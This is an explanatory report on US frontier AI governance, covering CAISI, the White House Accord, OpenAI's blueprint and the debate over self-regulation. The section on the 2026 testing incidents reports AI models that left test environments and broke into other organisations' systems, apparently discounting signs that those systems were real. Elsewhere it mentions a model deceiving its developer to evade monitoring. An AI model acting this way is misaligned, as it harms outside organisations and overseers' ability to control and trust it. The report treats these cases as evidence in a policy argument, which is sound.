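# Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: Building Lasting Public Institutions for AI Safety in the United States

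## Who oversees frontier AI now, and what the dispute is about

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One model can write software, explain a chemistry paper and plan a journey, and the newest ones also work as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person prompting each step. Few companies can afford to build them. By May 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to let the federal government test their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

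Those agreements are voluntary. No federal law on frontier safety requires a developer to test a model for danger or to withhold it if the test goes badly, so the company ordinarily decides. Developers, Congress, the states and the White House now disagree about whether that should change. The best-known statement of one side is OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, 2026, which starts from the premise that elected governments, not companies acting alone, must settle the rules. Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the blueprint came out a day after a White House executive order on frontier AI and in the same week as a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act.

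A law needs a more precise threshold than "most capable". Drafters often base it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations (ten trillion trillion) to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The money test spares universities and small firms. The Great American AI Act would set the revenue minimum at $50 million, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank. Compute is a rough proxy for capability. Because training is becoming more efficient, a model below the threshold may in time be as dangerous as one above it today, and Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may have to replace the one based on compute.

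### The risks at issue

The proposals focus on a few severe risks and mostly leave bias, lost jobs and children's use of chatbots to other laws. Cyberattack is the least hypothetical of these risks. A model that can find flaws in software helps defenders fix them, but it also helps attackers break in. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026.

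The worry about biological and chemical weapons is that a model could give expert guidance to someone who has the intent but lacks the training. OpenAI's blueprint also lists radiological and nuclear weapons, while Anthropic's framework names only biological ones.

Loss of control means that a system pursues goals its developer did not intend and the developer cannot reliably stop it. Anthropic proposes requiring companies to report incidents such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and did not arise in a test designed to provoke it.

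Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors and so speed up development, differs from the other risks because it is not a kind of attack or accident. OpenAI sees early signs of it in present systems and thinks it may become the defining safety problem of the coming decade. The main danger is that the other risks would arrive sooner, with less warning for public bodies. Anthropic therefore treats automated research as an amplifier of the other risks on its list. OpenAI adds that policymakers still lack reliable ways to measure recursive self-improvement, which complicates any attempt to legislate on it.

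### What exists today

Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017. Fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, and none gave any agency broad authority over how companies develop or use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In November 2026, Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, reviewed several federal proposals for audits, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms and found that none had passed.

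The companies' own safety frameworks fill part of the gap. In these documents, a developer sets out which dangers it tests for, what safeguards it applies and how it decides on release. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and a European Union code. The framework is therefore no longer purely self-regulation, in which companies set, apply and check their own rules with no legal duty to do so. Developers still write the contents themselves, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on requiring them to publish such documents.

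The legal duties come from the states. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut's law covers only whistleblowers and internal reporting. The federal government has executive orders, a set of voluntary company commitments that the White House calls its Accord on Super Intelligence, and a small testing unit in the Commerce Department.

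The federal government can nonetheless stop a model. In 2026 the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable using export controls, which Congress created for other purposes. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, traces that decision to a contest among officials and business leaders with access to the president, in which the department's own testers played a minor part. The present system combines voluntary testing with occasional coercive intervention, and no statute on frontier safety specifies when the government should intervene or on what evidence.

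### The testing unit and its three names

The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same week President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The department placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory for measurement and technical standards, to develop safety tests and evaluate the most advanced models. NIST was well suited to that work but less suited to being a watchdog, since its standards are normally voluntary and its staff have no tradition of imposing penalties.

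Some outsiders saw early that the institute was vulnerable. In July 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (2024) and two partner organisations sent senators a letter from 50 groups asking Congress to establish the institute by statute, but Congress did not. President Trump then repealed Biden's order, which the institute had been set up to support, though the institute itself continued.

In June 2025, the Department of Commerce renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It announced the change in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, in which Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that the main role had stayed more or less the same. The unit was renamed again after a September 2026 executive order told agencies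 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", which TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* described as a change of language, not technology. The unit is now called CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six official tasks that match the six in Lutnick's statement almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Most of the bills and commentary use the older name, CAISI.

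CAISI's tasks are to write guidelines, help industry develop voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate American and foreign models, coordinate with other agencies and represent the United States abroad. None of these tasks allows it to demand a model, delay a release or fine a company. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. No law prevented White House officials from telling it in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments, as Hindustan Times reported in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

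### How an American agency gets its powers

An agency's power over private companies comes from statute. Congress passes a law that creates the agency, or gives a new task to an existing one, and defines what the agency may require and from whom. A president can tell agencies how to use the powers they already have and can set up offices within a department, but cannot create a new legal duty for AI developers by order. The next president can cancel a predecessor's orders.

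The Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation, so a law that authorizes $100 million for an agency provides no money until Congress also appropriates it, usually year by year. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, noted in an April letter to House appropriators that Congress had given NIST $1.85 billion, of which $10 million was for CAISI. A loan from a federal technology fund brings CAISI's budget for the year to about $15 million, according to Transformer.

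The president nominates senior officers and the Senate confirms them, but Congress can let department heads fill lesser posts. CAISI's director holds one of these lesser posts, so a director can be appointed or removed quickly.

If the statute allows it, the agency can write rules with the force of law. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it must normally publish a draft, take comments from anyone, and explain its final choice. People or companies harmed by a rule can sue, and judges will strike the rule down if it goes beyond the statute or lacks a reasoned basis. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so the wording of the statute matters more. If a bill leaves "catastrophic risk" vague and relies on the agency to fill in the meaning, the agency's rule is likely to draw lawsuits.

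The executive branch created CAISI and defined its tasks, and Congress has done little more than fund it. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish it by statute. The House Science Committee's version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would require the Secretary of Commerce to establish a center within NIST and appoint a director. The center could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay scales, and the bill authorizes $20 million a year. A president could no longer abolish the center by order. But the director would have no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority, and the center would not have to publish its evaluations. Governments could not use what companies share with the center to regulate those companies, and the arrangement would end after five years.

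A bill can therefore give an agency a place in statute without giving it power over companies, or the reverse. Neither is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills had cleared the House Science Committee by mid-September 2026, but Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor.

### Legitimacy, accountability and durability

Supporters of a public regulator tend to call it more legitimate than company rule, more accountable and more lasting. These are three separate claims.

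An institution has legitimacy when those subject to it have good reason to accept its decisions, even those they dislike. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from the public's say in decisions, typically through elections, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that serve the public. Vivien Schmidt, who studies the European Union, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between input and output is open, fair and competent. An agency can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a secret testing unit might produce good results without giving the public any say.

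Accountability is narrower. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences. A company that publishes a safety report has met only the first of these conditions. Finally, durability is an institution's ability to keep its powers, staff, money and purpose when governments change. This requires more than survival. CAISI has survived a change of president, but with a new vocabulary and an uncertain purpose.

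Car safety illustrates input, throughput and output. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* compares CAISI to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whose researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and prescribe national standards. Input comes from elected legislators, who gave the federal government the power to set those standards in 1966. Throughput comes from letting anyone comment on a proposed standard. The output is a drop in US road deaths from about 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023, although better roads and medicine also contributed.

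The airbag rule tested the agency's accountability. In 1977 the government required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, but in 1981, under a new president, NHTSA scrapped the requirement before it took effect. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency had not given adequate reasons and sent the matter back. In Bovens's terms, NHTSA was the actor, the court was the forum, and the consequence was that the agency had to reconsider. The Transportation Department issued a new rule in 1984, and Congress wrote airbags into statute in 1991. The change of government delayed the policy but could not quietly end it. By contrast, when officials told CAISI to stop publishing, there was no rule or statutory duty that anyone could ask a court to enforce.

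NHTSA also shows that a safety agency can be strong without licensing each product. American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal standards and sell them without prior approval. The agency tests cars afterwards and can order a recall. This approach may not suit AI, because nobody can recall a model once its files are public.

### Four positions and five questions

By September 2026, the dispute was no longer the usual one between industry and its critics. WLRN reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development of AI capability, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had agreed. President Trump answered that talk of AI taking over the world was a "hoax". Four positions on oversight have formed.

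Defenders of self-regulation, including the White House, would let companies set and check their own standards under voluntary commitments. Trump calls this "tremendous self-policing", as quoted by AP. OpenAI would eventually require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before release, but the developer would still decide whether to release them. Anthropic would have independent evaluators examine developers and publish their views, and it offers lawmakers several ways to let an agency fine a company or stop a model when that process fails or finds a serious danger. The last group wants the government to approve models before release, or at least to set safety standards and have the power to block models before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) places two December 2026 bills, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, in this group. In September,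 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups had asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by government, not companies.

They part on five questions.

1. Can a federal evaluator stay independent of the president, and also avoid capture, the steering of a public body towards the interests of those it oversees? Former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices.
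2. Would the institution keep its powers, people and money after the next election? OpenAI asks for a permanent body; the House bill would let its center expire after five years.
3. Who should test the models, and who should pay? The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, whereas the MONITOR Act and Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government licenses to assess developers.
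4. Should federal law displace state law on the same risks, which lawyers call preemption? OpenAI says yes, once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Anthropic would allow it only if the federal regime at least matched the strongest measures in its own framework, and none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.
5. How could the public hold the regulator itself to account, when much of what it learns will be a trade secret or a matter of national security?

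## The case for company self-regulation

President Trump rejects calls for more AI regulation because he thinks it would hinder the United States in competing with China, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. He brokered a voluntary agreement with six companies instead of seeking a law. Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, share much of his suspicion of new regulation. Someone who sees risks in frontier AI can still hold this position if they believe a new regulator would do worse than companies working under existing law.

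### Why a regulator might do worse

The people who build a frontier model know the most about it. They watch it throughout training, keep the logs and can run it with its safeguards removed. An outside tester usually sees it late and briefly, and CAISI has about $15 million a year for such testing. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that a framework prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021, for example, contained no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had to add a chapter on such models late in the negotiations, whereas a company can rewrite its safety framework in weeks.

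A licensing office may also favour incumbents, because the fixed cost of an application is a greater burden for a small firm than for a large one. Vice President JD Vance made a version of this argument in Paris in February 2025, when he said that officials should ask who would benefit when a large incumbent requests safety rules. Privacy law provides some evidence. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites as the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018. The sites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15%, and concentration among those vendors rose by 17%. But that regulation applied to firms of every size, whereas the main frontier proposals exempt small developers, so a frontier licence is more likely to hurt a challenger just above the threshold.

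Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objects to licensing for other reasons. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he doubts that one body modelled on the Food and Drug Administration could handle risks as varied as those of a general-purpose technology. He expects both the industry and its opponents to pressure such a body, and he thinks licensing would concentrate too much power in one place. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, likewise warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies already has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. The Commerce Department's decision to block two Anthropic models in 2026 illustrates this worry. But the worry is an odd argument against having a statute, since a statute that set out when officials may intervene would restrain them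 too.

Another argument for self-regulation is foreign competition. Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office and helps lead the president's AI task force, argued in October that slowing down would not stop adversaries from advancing, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. How much this matters depends on how long regulation would delay companies. An American company could lose its lead if it had to wait many months for a licence, but an audit that runs alongside development might hardly slow it down. The White House has asked companies to undergo audits.

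These arguments are therefore strongest against a licensing office with detailed technical rules, and much weaker against a law that would require audits without prescribing the methods. Developers' superior knowledge is a good reason for them to run tests, but not to be the only judges of the results. Ball partly agrees. He thinks laissez-faire is unlikely to work for AI and wants private bodies to do much of the checking of safety claims.

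Cato's scholars do not oppose all legislation either. In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, Frazier (2026) would reserve new governance for clear market failures affecting AI adoption and research, or for legal uncertainty that holds back important development. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, Londono (2026) sees value in a federal statute if it replaces the patchwork of state laws. Londono also expects any bill to face a possible presidential veto, and *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono 2026) treats that prospect as an opening for light-touch legislation.

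### The White House Accord

The administration's answer is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six company leaders signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House now lists Musk's company as SpaceX. Microsoft sent representatives to the meeting but did not sign.

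The text fits on one page. Each company that trains or deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
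2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and sees that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they accepted that turning the measures into law may make sense "over time". Asked whether the agreement was binding, Trump said he thought it was "morally binding", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Londono (2026) writes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the Accord is in many ways a positive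 step towards a standard for self-regulation but leaves questions unanswered.

Listed companies use a similar arrangement for their accounts. Managers maintain controls, internal auditors check them, an outside firm checks again, and a board committee reads the reports. In finance, however, Congress and regulators have settled matters that the Accord leaves open. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board that registers and inspects the auditors of listed companies. Those auditors check accounts against common accounting rules, and a company that files false accounts can face prosecution.

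The Accord has no equivalent. It sets no qualifications for auditors, so a company could hire a specialist laboratory or a general consultancy. Whether an auditor can be independent of the client who pays it is a separate problem. The Accord also prescribes no method, so one auditor might attack a model for weeks while another reads policy documents and interviews managers, and both could report that the controls work. Finally, it attaches no consequence to failure. National Law Review points out that the Accord names no agency to supervise compliance and imposes no penalties, and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* adds that companies need not publish their audit results. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

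Existing law could help enforce companies' voluntary commitments. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a firm that publicly promises an audit and never commissions one. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of breaking an earlier order, which had followed a complaint about broken privacy promises. Vague promises are harder to enforce than precise ones, however, because a company that promises only an audit has arguably kept its word if it hires any auditor for any sort of review.

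### The deadlines and the Super Intelligence Force

The September text had no dates, but the White House published a timetable after officials met the six signatories on December 3, 2026. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The terms for board committees are softer. Each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by January 31 to review compliance, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor hired in December may also start work before the company has settled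 the standards to audit against.

The Super Intelligence Force, an interagency task force that Trump announced on October 4, organized the meeting. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs it. Its three vice chairs are Kupor, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The task force reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

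Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days to produce a report. The report is therefore due around February 12, 2027. The Force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. At that first meeting, the members discussed no new laws but agreed to develop a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The charter goes further and proposes examining whether the law should require such warnings, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

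Some of the Force's leaders sound less committed to self-regulation than the president does. Kupor told CNBC that the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had done their work. He suggested that auditors report to corporate boards while officials remain able to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. The companies signed up to a different system, and the Force has no power to create the one Kupor described. Representative Lori Trahan, the sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, criticised the initiative for lacking a durable strategy authorized by Congress.

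### How companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies accepted eight voluntary commitments negotiated by the Biden White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, the files that hold a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. For securing model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

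A company can score low in this study because it broke its promise or because it kept the promise without publicly saying so. The second explanation is quite plausible for security, where publishing details may help a thief. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is true, and this is a weakness of a voluntary system even when every company behaves well.

In Seoul in 2024, companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that followed against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. It may be harsh to hold a young industry to standards developed for aircraft and reactors, and the scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they do. But the low scores are harder to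 excuse given that a company could have reached 52% by copying the best practices already present across the twelve frameworks.

Some lapses were simply delays. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its safety documentation weeks later, which led 60 British parliamentarians to accuse the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and finished it in August.

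Companies have also revised their frameworks, and not always to weaken them. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks and expanded its coverage of models that might resist human control. That April, OpenAI had partly loosened its own framework by reserving the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a central promise of its 2023 policy, to stop training more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. It argued that stopping alone while others continued would not make the world safer, and it added regular public risk reports.

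Anthropic may well be right about the effect of stopping alone. If so, self-regulation has a serious problem, because a company cannot realistically keep its most demanding promises unless its rivals keep them too. An agreement among six companies could in principle solve this, but the Accord gives them no way to punish a company that breaks it. Coordination also carries legal risk. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and warn that joint standard-setting may raise similar concerns.

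Self-regulation has had mixed results in other industries. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared American chemical firms inside and outside Responsible Care, a voluntary programme that then had no real penalties. Members did not improve their environmental performance faster than non-members, and may have improved more slowly. The nuclear industry did better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit every plant and whose ratings affect what owners pay for insurance. The institute is backed by a federal regulator that can close plants. This fits the argument in the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) that the Accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed.

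### The 2026 testing incidents

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, had happened during internal testing of OpenAI's models. Anthropic, Google and Meta later disclosed incidents of their own. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorization. Anthropic explained in its September review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the real internet. It also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

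Defenders of self-regulation can cite these disclosures, which no federal statute on frontier safety required. California's law does require reports of critical safety incidents, but its definition depends largely on death, injury or catastrophic risk and may not cover a break-in during a test. The companies published embarrassing facts anyway, and within weeks the Accord included a commitment to stop models from entering systems in unintended ways. Defenders can also plausibly argue that penalties would have made the companies less candid. American aviation has applied this reasoning since 1976. NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots, who in return receive some protection from penalties for unintentional violations.

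Disclosure reveals only the incidents a company has found and chosen to publish. PYMNTS reports that some of the organisations the models entered never noticed, so their silence doesn't show that nothing else happened. UK government testers reported a separate case involving an Anthropic model. Common Dreams cites an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, though many of these may be trivial. Unless an outsider can inspect the logs, nobody can say what share of the serious incidents the public has heard about. In aviation, pilots' voluntary reports work alongside compulsory accident reporting and a federal board that investigates crashes.

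The incidents also weaken the argument based on developers' superior knowledge. The companies had built the test environments themselves, yet sometimes the first sign of failure was that a model had already entered another organisation's systems. Kupor points to product liability as a reason for companies to take care, but an organisation cannot sue over a break-in it does not know about. Economists call such costs to outsiders an externality, a standard form of market failure. They might even meet Frazier's narrower test if fear of such incidents held back adoption.

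The disclosures are good evidence that several companies will admit failures under public scrutiny, but they do little to show that the companies catch most failures, or that they would stay as open when an admission threatened a major release.

### What the first audits could show

The Accord's audits could improve on this evidence, depending on what the companies allow the auditors to see and publish. A clean report alone would be weak evidence that a system is sound, since a superficial audit would also produce one.

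An independent search of test logs would be much more informative. Suppose an auditor examined a random sample of test runs, without seeing the company's incident list, and found ten serious incidents. If the company had already recorded nine of them, its monitoring would look fairly good, but if it had recorded only three, its public disclosures would probably have missed most of the problem. Ten incidents would give only a rough estimate of the share the company records, but outsiders currently have no estimate.

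The case for self-regulation would also be stronger if auditors reported serious faults and companies responded against their commercial interest, for instance by delaying a release or restricting a profitable product. It would be stronger still if companies agreed on a common method, so that readers could compare Meta's result with Google's, and if they published the auditor's name, qualifications and terms of access.

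The position would lose support if companies missed these modest deadlines, limited auditors to reading policies, or replaced an auditor after an adverse report. Ignoring a warning would be worse, because the Accord makes both the internal team and the board committee responsible for ensuring that the company fixes known problems. Secrecy would leave the question unresolved, which is awkward for the Accord's defenders because they want Congress to rely on it in place of a law. The Accord sets no date for auditors to finish and does not require publication, so a company could keep every promise in it through 2027 without giving the public any result to judge.

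## OpenAI's blueprint: a federal evaluator that advises but cannot block

In June 2026, OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, asked Congress to require developers of the most capable models to let CAISI test them before release. The developer would still decide whether to release the model after hearing CAISI's advice. The White House Accord, which OpenAI signed that September, does not include this testing requirement.

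Because OpenAI holds that elected governments should settle the rules, it also argues that no single lab, company or interest group should decide how fast AI advances. Its leaders expressed a version of this view in 2023, when they wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for it. OpenAI now proposes a conventional mechanism, in which Congress passes a law and a federal agency tells policymakers what the models can do.

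OpenAI also has a practical reason for involving the government. Federal agencies hold classified intelligence, employ specialists in cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence, and run secure computers. If the relevant knowledge is secret, a company may be unable to judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen would help an attacker. Khan, who reviewed the proposal clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, agrees that the government has these assets. But it still lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods and enough of the people who understand them. Khan adds that Congress needs its own policy expertise, since only ratifying a company's draft would hardly satisfy the proposal's premise of democratic governance.

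The blueprint has three parts: national rules built on state laws, a stronger CAISI, and a plan to make the country more resilient to attacks and accidents.

### National rules built on state laws

OpenAI calls its approach to legislation "reverse federalism". States try out rules first, and Congress then adopts the ones on which they have converged. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, described the sequence in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026). California established a disclosure system, New York showed that another state could adopt it, and Illinois added independent verification. The federal version would require developers to:

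- evaluate their models for severe risks, apply safeguards, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable;
- publish a safety framework and reports on how they test models and decide on release, with redactions for security and trade secrets;
- hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow the rules and their own framework;
- report critical safety incidents involving deployed models;
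- protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and insiders;
- refrain from retaliating against employees who report serious concerns.

Companies that failed to meet these duties would face "enforceable consequences" and would remain liable for severe harms. OpenAI does not say how large the penalties should be or which agency should impose them.

Starting from state law helps because developers already know the rules and lawmakers can borrow tested wording. In return, the federal framework would displace state laws on the same risks. OpenAI's president helps fund a political committee that campaigns for such preemption, according to Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*.

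### Building up CAISI

OpenAI wants Congress to establish CAISI permanently by statute and fund it properly. Khan reads the House draft of the Great American AI Act as implying about $100 million a year, compared with roughly $15 million now. Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, so Khan expects the main costs to be expert staff and secure computing facilities.

The director would report to the Secretary of Commerce or another senior Cabinet official, and the White House would coordinate help from other agencies. This would give the director more influence in Washington but less independence from the president.

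OpenAI would copy the hiring powers of CHIPS for America, the Commerce Department programme that subsidises semiconductor plants and could recruit specialists quickly. Its plan would also let AI researchers work temporarily in government. Khan points out that faster hiring does not close the pay gap with industry. Temporary staff may also test the companies they came from and later return to them, yet OpenAI proposes no cooling-off periods or recusal rules.

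National security agencies would lend CAISI people and data, and CAISI would get access to classified computers that can run frontier models. For this to work, CAISI's staff would need clearances, and other agencies would need a lawful way to share classified information with a Commerce Department office.

A simpler way to bring in secret knowledge would be to give the whole job to an intelligence agency. The White House's June order did roughly that by putting the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of assessing risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). Sam Altman praised the order, but Lehane said OpenAI would try to persuade the president to give evaluation to CAISI, which already had sophisticated tests and a working relationship with OpenAI and Anthropic. Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New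 Policy Blueprint*, argued that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency is also less likely to turn into a licensing system.

CAISI would also certify private assessors, fund new ones and write their standards. The full design has three separate checks:

| Check | Who does it | When | What it covers | Who gets the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release evaluation | CAISI | Before public release | The model's capabilities, safeguards and overall risk | The public, from the developer |
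| Technical assessment | Private assessors certified by CAISI | Periodically | Progress towards recursive self-improvement, powerful models in internal use, security, monitoring | CAISI |
| Compliance audit | An auditor hired by the developer | Every year | Whether the developer follows the law and its own framework | Not specified |

The technical assessments are important because a company can use a powerful model internally for months, including to build the next one, before it releases anything. If the government tested models only just before release, it would learn about recursive self-improvement rather late.

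### How the mandatory evaluation would work

OpenAI would make the evaluation compulsory only after CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. It would then run as follows.

1. Policymakers set a capability threshold, and only the most capable models need an evaluation. They also specify how much a later version must change before it needs another one.
2. The developer submits the model before public release. It may share the model with other outside testers before CAISI's review or alongside it.
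3. CAISI tests what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how risky the resulting product would be. A model that can plan a cyberattack may be fairly safe to release if its filters reliably stop such requests, and dangerous if a simple trick defeats them.
4. CAISI recommends mitigations. It might, for example, suggest stronger filters or a release limited to vetted customers.
5. The developer decides whether to release the model. It must publish the findings and explain how it responded.
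6. If CAISI has not finished by a deadline set in statute, the developer may release the model without penalty. The rule applies even if CAISI simply had too few people or computers.

OpenAI wants narrow coverage to spare startups and researchers. Covering few models would also keep CAISI's workload manageable. OpenAI proposes publication instead of a veto. With publication, customers, journalists and members of Congress could see that a developer had ignored CAISI's advice and could hold it against the company.

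OpenAI says less about why CAISI should have no blocking authority. It wants several sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper", and to protect iterative deployment, its practice of releasing models in steps and learning from how people use them. Khan, who criticizes this part of the design, accepts that it is legitimate to try to keep a government censor from standing between a company and its public.

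The deadline follows from the same choice, because without one CAISI could block a model by never finishing the evaluation. Lehane also argued in the July essay that speed matters for security, because trusted defenders need new models soon enough to stay ahead of attackers.

Khan compares the arrangement to a well-funded government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a disclosure rule attached. This may slightly understate the force of CAISI's advice. Developers would also have a legal duty to apply appropriate safeguards, so a company that released a model despite a serious warning might break the law, and CAISI's report would be strong evidence against it. But any penalty would come after the release, and would depend on what "appropriate" meant and who enforced the duty.

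Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, expects the government to act if a test result is alarming enough, whatever powers CAISI has. The Commerce Department's use of export controls against two Anthropic models makes this plausible. Denying CAISI the authority to block might therefore only move the decision to other officials.

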